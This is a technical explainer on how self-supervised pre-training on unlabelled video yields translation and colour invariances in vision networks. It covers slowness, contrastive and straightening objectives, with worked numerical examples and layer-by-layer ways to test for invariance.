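# Invariances learned from unlabelled video: how self-supervised pre-training produces them and how to test for them layer by layer

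## What the question asks: invariance, unlabelled video and pre-training

Self-supervised pre-training trains a neural network in two stages. In the first stage, the network trains on unlabelled data, and the training targets come from the data itself. For example, the network may have to give matching responses to two croppings of one photograph, or fill in a hidden patch from the patches around it. In the second stage, the same network trains on labelled examples, often far fewer of them, to do the intended task, such as naming the object in a picture. The method is appealing because unlabelled data is abundant and cheap, while labels can be expensive or impossible to get, as Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*.

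Unlabelled video may be useful for the first stage, pre-training. When a cup slides across a table, neighbouring frames show the same cup at different positions, without anyone having to label them. A network trained to respond alike to neighbouring frames might learn to ignore the cup's position, and should then need fewer labelled cups later. The same reasoning applies to films of animated shapes and to simulated retinal waves, the patterns of spontaneous activity that spread across the retina before an animal can see. It can fail in several ways. For example, the network may already tolerate shifts because of its architecture, or the labelled stage may erase what the network learned from the video.

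### Layers, readouts and fine-tuning

A vision network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. A layer's response to an image is the array it produces when the network is given that image. In a convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across the image, the response is a block of channels × height × width (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022, *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*). Each channel is a map of where one pattern occurs. ResNet-18, a common eighteen-layer network, turns a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into 512 maps of 7 × 7 values by its last convolutional layer. It then averages each map into a single number, so its final classifier works from 512 numbers. Below, h(x) is the response to image x of the layer under study.

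After pre-training, an experimenter can use the labelled set in two ways. A linear readout (often called a "linear probe") freezes every weight in the network and trains a single linear classifier on h(x), which scores each class by a weighted sum of the response's entries. A classifier this simple cannot make up for a poor response, so high accuracy means that flat boundaries already separated the classes in that layer's responses. Fine-tuning continues to train all the weights on the labelled task. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) explains that the readout measures whether the relevant information is linearly accessible, while fine-tuning measures how good the pre-trained weights are as a starting point. The same distinction applies to images. A readout should therefore be compared with one from a frozen network with random weights, and fine-tuning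 with training the same network from scratch.

Fine-tuning usually gives better accuracy than training only the classifier, but it can do worse on images unlike the labelled ones. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on ten datasets. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 83% to 85% on images like the labelled ones and lowered it from 66% to 59% on images from elsewhere. Their explanation uses a simplified model in which the prediction is v·Bx, where B is the pre-trained feature extractor and v is the classifier. Training on the labelled set changes B only along directions that the labelled inputs span. Responses to inputs outside that span stay the same while v adapts to the altered responses, so the classifier no longer fits the responses it receives for unfamiliar images.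 A labelled set in which every object sits in the centre of the frame looks like a case where this could happen, since objects near the edge are then unfamiliar. But the ten tests involved changes of dataset, not position, so they only suggest that fine-tuning might reduce accuracy on shifted objects.

### Invariance, equivariance and collapse

Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, give the usual definition of invariance. A response h is invariant to a transformation t if

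h(t(x)) = h(x)

for every image x: transform the input and the response stays the same. A response is equivariant if it changes in a way that matches the transformation. Kvinge and colleagues write this as f(gx) = g f(x), where g acts on the image on the left-hand side and on the response on the right. If g does nothing to the response, the equation reduces to invariance, which is therefore a special case.

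When a small object in a row of ten pixels moves from pixel 3 to pixel 7, the peak in an equivariant layer that detects it also moves from 3 to 7 and keeps its height, so the layer's response still shows where the object is. An invariant layer gives the same response before and after the move, so the object's position can't be recovered from that response. Losing the position doesn't matter for naming the object, but it would matter for picking it up.

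Which invariances are useful therefore depends on the task. Purushwalkam and Gupta's ideal is a response invariant to exactly those changes that do not alter the correct label. A transformation can preserve the label only up to a point. *Emergence of Selective Invariance in Hierarchical Feed Forward Networks* (2017) gives the example of a handwritten 6, which is still a 6 after a small rotation but becomes a 9 at 180 degrees.

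Invariance alone is also easy to achieve, since a function that returns the same constant for every image is perfectly invariant. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, therefore pair it with selectivity, which requires that two images share a response only if one is a transformed version of the other. Training for invariance can cause a network to lose selectivity altogether, which is called collapse. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, prove that a constant network attains zero loss, the minimum, if the objective only rewards agreement between two views of an image and prediction of its hidden patches, both measured by squared distance. The same can happen with video when the task is to predict the response to the next frame from the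 response to the current one. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out that if every frame gets the same response, a predictor that always outputs that response is always right.

A collapsed network is useless for classification, since no readout can do better than chance on it, but the training loss does not reveal the collapse. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) trained networks on two standard image sets with an objective that had this flaw. Training accuracy climbed quickly and then declined while the loss kept falling. In dimensional collapse, a partial form, responses still vary but only along a few directions. A high invariance score is also inconclusive by itself, since Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random weights can be more invariant than trained ones. Any test of invariance should also check that different objects still get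 different responses.

### What convolution gives, and what stride takes away

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position. If the image shifts by a whole number of pixels, the map of responses shifts with it, except at the borders. This is equivariance, which people often mistake for invariance. Invariance requires discarding the positions, for instance by summing each map over all of them. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, show that a network that does this at the end, and never skips a position before then, gives the same output for a pattern and its shifted copy, whether or not the pattern resembles anything in the training set.

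Most practical networks do skip positions. To save computation, they shrink their maps by moving the filter or pooling window two steps at a time (a stride of 2), which keeps every other value. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example with max-pooling, which takes the largest value in each window. With windows of two and a stride of 2, the signal [0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1] becomes [0,1,0,1]. If the signal moves by one pixel, the output becomes [1,1,1,1], which is not a shifted copy of the first output. Averaging the output over positions does not make it invariant either, because the average rises from 0.5 to 1. Taking the maximum at every position preserves equivariance, but subsampling afterwards destroys it.

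Equivariance still holds exactly for shifts by a multiple of the stride, but strides multiply from layer to layer. InceptionResNetV2, a deep image classifier, has an overall stride of 60, and Azulay and Weiss conclude that one should expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. In the networks they tested, shifting an image by a single pixel could change the top prediction for up to 30% of images. Zhang proposes blurring before subsampling. In the example, this gives [.5,1,.5,1] before the shift and [.75,.75,.75,.75] after it, both of which average .75. Azulay and Weiss reply that the nonlinear steps in later layers can undo this effect, so blurring does not guarantee invariance in a deep network.

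Natural video is full of shifts smaller than a pixel, and convolutional layers are not equivariant to these shifts even without stride. McGreivy and Hakim (2022), in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations*, take a four-pixel image of an edge, [0,0,1,1], and a filter that detects it. If the scene moves half a pixel before the image is taken, the pixels become [0,0,0.5,1] and the same filter no longer detects the edge.

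*Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella, 2025) distinguishes architectural equivariance, which holds whatever the weights are, from learned equivariance, which depends on them. Only learned equivariance can be attributed to pre-training on video.

### Online invariance

A network may recognise dogs in every part of an image because it was trained on dogs in every part. The literature calls this trained invariance. Online invariance is a stronger property. A system that has it can learn a new object at one position and then recognise it at positions where it has never been shown that object or any other of its kind.

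People have a good deal of translation invariance. Blything, Biscione and colleagues (2020), in *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation*, taught volunteers to sort 24 unfamiliar objects into two categories while an eye-tracker made sure that each object fell on a known part of the retina. When the objects were flashed for a tenth of a second at a new position 9 degrees away, accuracy was at least 80%, against 50% for guessing. In later experiments, recognition held up across displacements of 18 degrees.

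A network can acquire online invariance from earlier training on other objects, which is the aim of pre-training on video, and that training doesn't need class labels. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, trained a network only to judge whether two transformed images showed the same object. On new categories from the same collection, it was right more than 90% of the time for shifts, rotations and changes of size, brightness and contrast, but not for changes of viewpoint. The experimenters knew which pairs matched, whereas training on unlabelled video relies on the assumption that frames close in time show the same thing.

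### Four claims

"Video pre-training makes networks invariant" packs together four claims, and any of them can fail while the ones before it hold.

1. The sequence contains the transformation.
2. The training objective turns the transformation into invariance.
3. The invariance survives supervised training.
4. The invariance helps on a task.

One can check whether a video contains a transformation before training anything. A film of a red square drifting under constant light contains translation but no colour change. To learn translation invariance, a network also needs to see the same object in different positions. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation, but They Can Learn to Be*, divided the canvas into nine areas and confined each of 18 letters to one of them. The network saw letters in every area but recognised each letter only in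 its own. That experiment was supervised and used still images, but the same requirement probably applies to video.

The main difficulty in crediting the objective with an invariance is that video methods may also use augmentations, which are artificial changes such as random crops and colour jitter. A crop shifts the object and jitter recolours it, so the invariance may come entirely from the augmentations rather than from changes over time in the video. Kvinge and colleagues found self-supervised networks no more invariant than supervised ones, except where the objective was contrastive (pulling matched images together and pushing others apart) and the augmentations included the transformation being tested.

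Supervised training can erase an invariance or create one. In the nine-area work's companion experiments, networks learned to recognise rendered 3D objects all over the canvas with at least 95% accuracy, but further training on the same objects at a single position cut this to about 80%. Supervised training with random crops teaches some tolerance to shifts by itself, so a network's final invariance is evidence for the effect of pre-training only if an otherwise identical network without pre-training is less invariant.

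Invariance can reduce the number of labelled examples a learner needs, as a counting argument by Anselmi and colleagues shows. If an object that fits a k × k window can appear anywhere in a p × p image with a plain background, a linear learner needs about (p/k)² times as many labelled examples as it would if every object were centred. For a 56-pixel object in a 224-pixel image, that is 16 times as many. Real backgrounds are not plain, however, and an invariance that erases something the labels depend on does harm. Whether an invariance helps also depends on how performance is measured. Across 26 pre-trained models, Marks and colleagues found that linear-readout accuracy on the pre-training dataset was on average the best predictor of how the models ranked on other datasets, but that accuracy after fine-tuning on a tenth of the labels better predicted their ranking after fine-tuning on those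 datasets.

Translation and colour change are the standard test cases because an experimenter can apply either to any image in graded amounts, usually without changing what the object is. Comparing them is also useful because convolution partly handles shifts by design but gives no comparable help with colour changes.

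## How a training objective turns change over time into invariance

An object usually stays in view for many video frames, so a response that stays steady while the pixels change probably depends on something lasting, such as which object is in view. Several training objectives reward this steadiness directly, and each needs some way to prevent collapse, in which the network gives the same response to every input.

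### The trace rule

Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, proposed an early version. It is a local learning rule, meaning that it adjusts each connection using only the activity at its two ends. An ordinary Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when its input and the unit it feeds are active at the same moment. Földiák's rule, now known as the trace rule, replaces the unit's current activity y with a running average of its recent activity, the trace ȳ:

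ȳ(t) = (1 − δ) ȳ(t − 1) + δ y(t)

change in w = α ȳ(t) (x(t) − w)

Here x is the input on the connection, w is the connection's weight, α is the learning rate and δ sets how quickly the trace fades.

Suppose a unit responds to a bar at position 1 but not at position 2, with δ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. When the bar is at position 1, the unit's trace rises from 0 to 0.5. In the next frame the bar is at position 2 and the unit is silent, but its trace is still 0.25. The connection from position 2 therefore grows from 0 to 0.1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.025, where the Hebbian rule would have left it at 0. After enough sweeps, the bar at position 2 activates the unit by itself. Földiák's units also compete, so only the most strongly driven one is active at a time. Without competition, every unit could learn to respond to everything.

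The rule works if whatever drove the unit a moment ago is probably still there. Rolls and Stringer (2001), in *Invariant object recognition in the visual system*, base this assumption on the continuity of sensory input in space and time. The assumption fails whenever the object changes. If object B replaces object A without a gap, the trace left by A also strengthens the unit's connections from B. Clutter causes a similar problem, because the trace can strengthen connections from anything in the scene. Masquelier (2007) dealt with clutter by reinforcing only the connections between the most active cells. In that model, which imitates the first stage of visual cortex, the upper cells became tolerant of small shifts by learning to combine lower cells that preferred the same edge orientation at slightly different positions.

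### Slow feature analysis

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, replaced the rule for individual connections with an explicit optimisation problem. Given an input x(t) that changes over time, the task is to find functions g₁, g₂, … whose outputs yⱼ(t) = gⱼ(x(t)) change as little as possible. The quantity to minimise is the average squared rate of change,

Δ(yⱼ) = ⟨ẏⱼ²⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over time. For video, this becomes the mean squared difference between successive frames. The outputs must also satisfy three constraints:

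- zero mean, ⟨yⱼ⟩ = 0
- unit variance, ⟨yⱼ²⟩ = 1
- decorrelation, ⟨yᵢyⱼ⟩ = 0 for every earlier output i

Without the unit-variance constraint, halving an output would cut its Δ to a quarter, so the best output would be zero. The zero-mean constraint rules out an output that always equals 1, which never changes but still satisfies ⟨y²⟩ = 1. Without decorrelation, every output would be a copy of the slowest one. Decorrelation also ranks the outputs from slowest to fastest.

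Each function works on one frame at a time, so a network can't produce a slow output by averaging over the last few seconds, as *Invariant Object Recognition with Slow Feature Analysis* (Franzius, Wilbert and Wiskott, 2008) points out. Any slowly varying quantity it outputs has to be recoverable from a single image.

For a fixed set of candidate functions, the problem has an exact solution. The method first combines and rescales the candidates so that they are uncorrelated, with zero mean and unit variance. Any output is then a weighted sum of them, with a vector of weights w, and the constraints only require the weight vectors to have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. An output's Δ is wᵀĊw, where the matrix Ċ contains the average products of the rescaled candidates' rates of change. The slowest output's weight vector is the eigenvector of Ċ with the smallest eigenvalue, and that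 eigenvalue is the output's Δ. Training can't get stuck in a poor solution, but the method scales badly with the size of the input, so its users apply it to small patches and stack the results in layers.

Wiskott and Sejnowski built such a stack of eight layers on a one-dimensional retina with 65 inputs. The same architecture learned translation invariance from moving patterns and size invariance from patterns that changed size, so the difference came from the training sequences. Ten or twenty training patterns were enough for it to generalise well to new ones. Performance fell when the network was trained on several invariances at once.

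### A worked example with two objects

In an eight-frame film, object A moves through positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, one per frame, and then object B does the same. One unit's output is +1 when A is present and −1 when B is present. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, as the constraints require. The output changes once in the seven steps between frames, by 2, so its mean squared change is 2²/7 ≈ 0.57.

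Another unit outputs 1 when any object is at position 1 and 0 otherwise. Before normalisation its outputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 1/4 and variance 3/16. Normalising divides each squared change by 3/16, so a change from 0 to 1 or back counts as 16/3. The unit changes three times in seven steps, so its mean squared change is 3 × (16/3)/7 = 16/7 ≈ 2.29. Slowness therefore favours the unit that ignores position.

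If the eight frames come in random order, that preference disappears. Whichever frame comes first in a neighbouring pair, four of the other seven show the other object, so the object unit's expected squared change is 4 × 4/7 = 16/7. The position unit changes in three out of seven pairs on average, which gives 16/3 × 3/7 = 16/7. Every normalised unit has the same expected squared change, so random order doesn't favour identity over position or any other property.

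| Order of the frames | "Which object" unit | "Position 1" unit |
|---|---|---|
| A crosses, then B crosses | 0.57 | 2.29 |
| All eight frames in random order (expected) | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Frames in random order within A's half and within B's half (expected) | 0.57 | 2.57 |

The last row matters when designing a shuffled control. Shuffling A's frames only among themselves removes the smooth motion, but the object unit still changes just once, so slowness favours identity as strongly as before. The object unit's advantage in this film comes from A's frames being consecutive and does not depend on the order of the positions.

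A unit whose output falls along half a cosine wave, from about 1.39 in the first frame to −1.39 in the last, changes more slowly over this film than the object unit does, with a mean squared change of only 0.17. It gives a different value to every position of every object, so it isn't invariant at all. This works because the film shows each picture only once, so each picture reliably indicates how much time has passed. If A crosses back and forth many times before B appears, a unit that varies with position changes on every crossing, while the object unit still changes only when the objects switch. A film meant to teach position invariance therefore needs many crossings per object, as in Franzius and colleagues' films, where the object changed with a probability of only 0.001 per frame while its position and angle changed continually.

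### What slow responses keep

In *Slow Feature Analysis*, a theoretical sequel to the 2002 paper, Wiskott (2003) derived the form of the slowest outputs when the functions are flexible enough to produce any output. In the case closest to the retina model, patterns cross the retina one at a time with blank intervals between them, and each output must have the same value in every blank interval. If the blanks are long, the slowest response to a pattern is approximately half a sine wave, which rises as the pattern enters, peaks in the middle and falls as the pattern leaves.

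Such a response is not strictly invariant, because its strength depends on position, but the outputs together can still identify the pattern. With P patterns, each on the retina for the same length of time, P outputs tie for slowest, and any rotated mixture of them is equally slow. The pattern then determines the direction of the vector of P outputs, and the position determines its length. Vectors for different patterns are perpendicular because of the decorrelation constraint. These outputs would therefore appear perfectly invariant in a test that compares directions, but not in one that compares distances. Wiskott also describes outputs that respond almost identically to every pattern, and so carry information only about where the pattern is.

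Slowness can therefore preserve position as well as identity, if position changes slowly enough. Franzius and colleagues trained a four-layer network on computer-rendered clusters of spheres that moved and rotated in front of a white background. In theory, up to N − 1 step-like outputs encode the identity of N objects, so the two objects in the eight-frame film need one. A simple classifier on the network's outputs named the object correctly about 96% of the time. A linear regression on the same outputs also recovered the horizontal position to within 5% of its range for the trained objects and 7% for new ones, compared with 28.9% for guessing. Franzius and colleagues conclude that the network represents what changes slowly or seldom and discards what changes quickly or often. What counts as slow depends on the film, so if the objects had jumped to a random position in every frame, the same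 objective would not have favoured keeping their positions.

### The contrastive loss over time

Deep networks usually learn by gradient descent on small batches of images, and the simplest slowness objective for a batch minimises the distance between the responses to neighbouring frames. This objective alone would allow the responses to collapse, so Jayaraman and Grauman use a contrastive version in *Slow and steady feature analysis*. It adds pairs of frames that are not neighbours and penalises the network when their responses are closer than a set margin. Frames count as neighbours if they lie within a temporal window, typically a second or less, so that the motion between them is too small to change the label. The best window depends on the video and has to be found by experiment.

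Most recent work uses a different contrastive loss, which compares each positive pair with many negatives at once. Aubret, Teulière and Triesch (2022), in *Embodied vision for learning object representations*, use a version called SimCLR-TT, in which the positive partner of an image is the frame just before or after it. The negatives are the other images in the batch. If s⁺ is the similarity between the responses to the positive pair, s₁, s₂, … are the similarities to the negatives and τ is a constant called the temperature, the loss for one image is

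−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)) ].

With a temperature of 0.1, a positive pair with similarity 0.6 and two negative pairs with similarities 0.5 and 0.2, the three exponentials are 403, 148 and 7, and the loss is −log(403/559) = 0.33. Raising the positive similarity to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.05. A collapsed network would have a similarity of 1 for every pair, and its loss would be log 3 = 1.10 at any temperature, so collapse no longer minimises the loss. The temperature sets how sensitive the loss is to the most similar negatives. At 0.1, the negative pair with similarity 0.5 accounts for 95% of the sum of the negatives' exponentials. At 0.5, raising the positive similarity from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the loss only from 0.82 to 0.62.

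In the eight-frame film, a window of one frame pairs A at position 1 with A at position 2, and position 2 with position 3, but never position 1 with position 4. Invariance across the whole range therefore has to build up through the chain of neighbouring positions. Negatives can work against this, because when a batch contains A at both ends of its path, the objective pushes apart the responses to those two frames as if they showed different things.

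The loss trains the network to respond similarly to images that occur close together in time, so the network can learn to represent anything those images share, not only the object's identity. Aubret, Teulière and Triesch simulated a toddler who rotated a toy and moved their eyes at every step but turned to a new toy only every ten steps. They expected the network to discard the rotations and eye movements but keep information about the toy, the background and the room, because all three changed equally slowly. Accuracy at recognising the toys fell as the number of different backgrounds grew.

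Neighbouring frames can also show different objects. In *Learning Object Semantic Similarity with Self-Supervision*, Aubret, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2024) joined short clips of household objects into long sequences in which objects from the same context, such as a kitchen, tended to follow one another. The trained network gave similar responses to objects from the same context. The similarity persisted when the experimenters assigned objects to contexts at random, so it came from the order of the clips and not only from shared backgrounds. The effect was strongest in the projection head, a few extra layers used only during pre-training, whose output is used to compute the loss. The layer below the head, which later tasks would normally use, was best at distinguishing individual objects. An invariance measured in the head may therefore be much weaker in the layer that a later classifier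 uses.

### Predicting what is missing

Other objectives use the same videos but don't reward similar responses to nearby frames. In masked pixel reconstruction, the method of VideoMAE, the network has to fill in the missing pixels of a video with most of its patches hidden, which requires information about position. Suppose the response to a four-pixel image records that A is present but not which pixel it occupies. If A is a single bright pixel of value 1, the best reconstruction is 1/4 everywhere, with an average squared error of 3/16 per pixel. A response that also records the position can bring the error to zero. Reconstruction also requires information about motion, because an object's position in a hidden frame depends on how it was moving in the visible ones. The objective therefore pushes the network to keep information that an invariant response would discard, although a later layer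 could still discard it.

A training objective can combine reconstruction and slowness. Struckmeier, Tiwari and Kyrki (2020), in *Autoencoding Slow Representations for Semi-supervised Data Efficient Regression*, added a slowness penalty to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The weight on the penalty sets how much the response may change between frames. One version of the penalty treats the response as a random drift whose permitted variance grows in proportion to the time between frames, so it needs no sharp temporal window. In their tests, networks with a slowness penalty matched or beat those without one, but no version of the penalty was best in every test.

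V-JEPA, a method from Meta, hides regions of a video and trains a network to predict a second network's features for those regions, instead of their pixels. The second network's weights are a slowly updated average of the first's. To avoid collapse, the method depends on this slow updating and on blocking gradients through the second network. Unlike pixel reconstruction, V-JEPA doesn't need to preserve unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves. V-JEPA 2 (2025) keeps this objective and trains on far more video.

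Feature prediction permits invariance without requiring it. *Composable Augmentation Encoding for Video Representation Learning* (Sun, Nagrani and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is true of predictive objectives in general. The final stage of the network, which makes the prediction, is given the distance to its target in time or space. It can use that distance to work out how the responses change, if they change predictably, or ignore it and copy them if they stay the same. In the eight-frame film, a network that responds only with "A" can predict the next response perfectly by copying, and one that responds with "A at position 2" can do so by adding one to the position. Sun and colleagues consider it easier for the network to store the useful information and leave the prediction to the final stage, so position and motion probably survive, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

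### Straight trajectories

Jayaraman and Grauman also proposed a second-order version of slowness, which they call steadiness. For three evenly spaced frames a, b and c, the response should change by the same amount from a to b as from b to c:

z(b) − z(a) ≈ z(c) − z(b).

The argument that steadiness leads to equivariance assumes that, over a short interval, approximately the same small transformation g, such as a shift, turns frame a into frame b and frame b into frame c. If the response changes consistently under g, it moves by some vector after one step and by about twice that vector after two. Ordinary slowness pushes this vector towards zero, but steadiness only requires it to stay the same, so a steady response can still encode position. Jayaraman and Grauman used both terms together with a supervised classification loss.

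*Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences* (Niu, Savin and Simoncelli, 2024) makes straightness the main objective of pre-training. Its loss is the negative of the average cosine between successive changes in the response, so a perfectly straight path has a loss of −1. If each position in the eight-frame film is a pixel that is bright when the object is there, then as the object moves from the first position to the third, the raw pixels change by (−1, 1, 0, 0) and then (0, −1, 1, 0). The cosine between these changes is −0.5, so the path bends sharply. A response made of the object's identity and its position number has a cosine of 1. A response that stays constant as A moves has no direction of change, so its cosine is undefined and the loss does not reward it for ignoring position.

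A network can also satisfy the straightness objective trivially, for example by producing the same straight line for every video. Niu and colleagues therefore added two terms that work like the constraints of slow feature analysis. One penalises any output that varies too little, and the other penalises correlations between outputs. For comparison, they trained the same seven-layer network with an invariance objective and the same two terms. The training data were 20-frame films of handwritten digits that moved, rotated or changed size. A linear readout could recover the digit's identity from either network, but decoders could recover its location, size and orientation only from the straightened one. Extending the straightened network's path in a straight line also predicted these properties in the next frame almost as accurately as the decoders recovered them from the current one, except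 when a digit bounced off an edge or reversed its change of size.

In the straightened network, videos of the same digit undergoing the same change followed nearly parallel paths, and these paths were nearly perpendicular to the direction the identity classifier used. The classifier could therefore identify the digit regardless of movement along its path, even though the network still represented that movement.

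Training with the straightening objective on shuffled frames gave poor decoding. If three different positions on a line come in random order, the average cosine between successive steps is −1/3, compared with 1 when they come in order. Niu and colleagues' invariance objective compares each frame with a randomly chosen frame of the same film, so the order of frames doesn't affect it. Straightening therefore uses information in the frame order that this kind of invariance training doesn't.

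Niu and colleagues also tested robustness on small photographs, which they turned into three-frame films with gradual shifts, zooms and colour changes. They trained a ResNet-18 on these films with each objective and added a linear readout. The straightened network kept much more of its accuracy than the invariant one under pixel noise and under adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes to an image that are calculated to cause errors. The two were almost equally accurate on clean images. Straightening also helped against many of 18 common types of image damage, but the invariant network did better on fog and on changes of brightness, contrast and saturation, all of which its training had included, directly or indirectly. The straightened network had a second straightening loss on an early block, which Niu and colleagues found increased robustness further. Adding a straightening term to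 four existing self-supervised methods made all four more resistant to attack. Most of this evidence comes from artificial films, although straightening also increased resistance to noise on real videos of hand gestures. Straightness can also be measured in networks trained in other ways.

### Time-equivariant losses

A contrastive loss over time removes motion by design. If an encoder processes one frame at a time, motion appears only as a difference between successive responses, and the loss shrinks that difference. Sun and colleagues give the example of a video in which someone slices an orange. If the whole orange and the slices must produce the same response, the network can still recognise the fruit but may no longer be able to tell whether it has been cut. They address this by giving the projection head the time shift between the two clips, for example "five seconds later", so that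 the head can account for the difference and the encoder below it can keep the state of the orange. Their encoder preserved location and the direction of time better than one trained without this information.

Jenni and Jin (2021), in *Time-Equivariant Contrastive Video Representation Learning*, instead reward a network for representing the relation between two moments. They take two clips from each of two videos, so that both pairs of clips have the same relation, such as the same time shift or the same difference in playback speed. A small second network turns the first network's responses to each pair into a vector. The loss treats the two vectors as a positive pair, pulling them together and pushing away vectors for other relations. Because the positive pair comes from different videos with the same change in time, the network can't reduce the loss by ignoring time.

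The equivariance loss added only 2.3 points to Jenni and Jin's accuracy at recognising human actions with linear readouts. Their full method reached 74.1%, compared with 54.2% for a standard contrastive loss, which treats clips from different times in one video as the same thing. But the full method also trained the network to classify playback speed, playback direction and the order of clips, and those tasks plus the standard loss reached 71.8% without the equivariance loss. The equivariance loss alone reached only 36.2%.

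Jenni and Jin trained the network to respond the same way despite random crops and colour changes. It learned to ignore position from the crops, not from the order of the frames. When they made the network equivariant to these spatial changes as well as to time, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.7%.

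## Testing invariance through accuracy

A network can identify objects correctly at every position without being invariant to position. Whether high accuracy is evidence of invariance depends on which transformed images were in the labelled training set and which appeared only in the test. Experimenters commonly use three tests.

| Test | Labelled training images | Test images | What high accuracy shows |
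|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout on transformed copies | All positions or colours | All positions or colours | Flat boundaries separate the classes despite the changes |
| One position, then all | One position | All positions | Online invariance |
| Nearby frames and altered images | Ordinary photographs | Neighbouring video frames, corrupted or recoloured copies | Stable answers under those particular changes |

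A four-pixel example shows how the first two tests can disagree. Suppose object A is a single pixel of value 1 and object B a single pixel of value −1, each on a background of zeros. The layer under study outputs the pixels unchanged. It isn't invariant to position, because its response changes completely when an object moves. A linear readout trained on both objects at all four positions can still learn a weight of 1 for every pixel. A then scores 1 and B scores −1 at every position, so the readout is always right. If the training images show the objects only at position 1, the other three pixels are always 0, so their weights stay at their starting value, say 0. Both objects then score 0 at position 2, and the readout's accuracy there is at chance. A layer that outputs the sum of the pixels, which doesn't depend on position, passes both tests.

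### Readouts trained on transformed copies

In the first test, an experimenter copies labelled images at many positions or in many colours, trains a linear readout on some of the copies and tests it on the others. The readout can score highly even if the network's response changes a great deal between copies, because it can give each position its own weights.

The test is still useful for comparing networks. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) built small images for this purpose by pasting cut-out photographs of 61 objects onto nature scenes. They could apply 18 kinds of transformation to the objects, including shifts, rotations, hue changes and blur. Each class came from a single photograph, so two images of a class differed only in the transformation and the background.

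The experimenters trained pairs of networks, with labels, on 30 objects. One network in each pair saw the three kinds of transformation that a later task would use, and the other saw three different kinds. They then froze both networks and trained a new linear layer on each to recognise other objects under the later task's transformations. The two networks had been almost equally accurate on their own training tasks, but the one trained with the matching transformations was much more accurate on the new objects. This gap was larger than the differences from changing the architecture or raising the number of training images from 1,000 to 500,000. On ordinary photographs, where the experimenters had less control over the transformations, the gap was about as large as the effect of architecture and no larger than the effect of the number of images.

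Speicher and colleagues also ran an experiment with eight nested sets of transformations. Networks pre-trained on every transformation in the later task, with or without extra ones, reached almost 100% accuracy. The more of the task's transformations were missing from pre-training, the lower the accuracy. Extra invariances didn't lower accuracy as long as the task didn't need the information they removed. A test of video pre-training could use the same design by comparing pre-training on a film in which objects move with pre-training on one in which the same objects stand still.

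### One position in training, every position in the test

Biscione and Bowers ran the second test on a range of architectures in the same 2021 study as the nine-area experiment with letters. They placed 50 × 50 pixel items on a black 224 × 224 canvas. In the one-location version of each data set, every item sat halfway up the left edge. In the fully translated version, an item could be anywhere as long as all of it was visible. An item at the right edge was therefore 174 pixels from where the network had learned it, about three and a half times the item's width.

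Biscione and Bowers used five data sets of ten classes each: handwritten digits (MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), rendered 3D objects from the ShapeNet collection, and Leek10, which has only one image per class. They trained each network on a data set with every item at one location until it reached at least 95% accuracy, then tested it on the same items across the canvas. Because the items were the same, a failure had to come from the new position rather than an unfamiliar example of the class.

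They also measured accuracy with the items centred on each point of a 19 × 19 grid and drew the results as a heat map. Heat maps are useful because very different failures can have the same average accuracy. With ten classes, a network that is perfect on 78% of the canvas and performs at chance on the rest averages about 80%, and so does a network that is right 80% of the time everywhere.

The seven networks were AlexNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG16 with and without batch normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's responses), and two versions of VGG16 altered to tolerate shifts, one with Zhang's blurring before subsampling and one with wider padding at the borders. Each network started either from random weights or from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Every condition had three repetitions.

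Most networks that started from random weights recognised items only near the left edge. AlexNet and plain VGG16 performed at chance on all five data sets. Batch normalisation helped a little, and the two altered networks did slightly better still on some data sets. Only DenseNet-121 was accurate on most data sets without pre-training, possibly because each of its layers also receives the outputs of earlier ones.

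The ResNet-50 result shows why invariance shouldn't be inferred from an architecture diagram. The untrained ResNet-50 did poorly even though it averages each of its final maps over all positions, which should discard position. Adding the same averaging step to an untrained VGG16 raised its accuracy across the canvas to 98%. The untrained ResNet-50's heat map showed a checkerboard of good and bad positions, a pattern that usually comes from strides.

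Pre-training on ImageNet improved accuracy at unseen positions for every network and every data set. On a separate set of 26 handwritten letters, VGG16 reached 84% with pre-training and 5% without it, compared with 3.8% for guessing. The benefit was smaller when the one-location data set was harder, and smaller for the ShapeNet objects than for digits.

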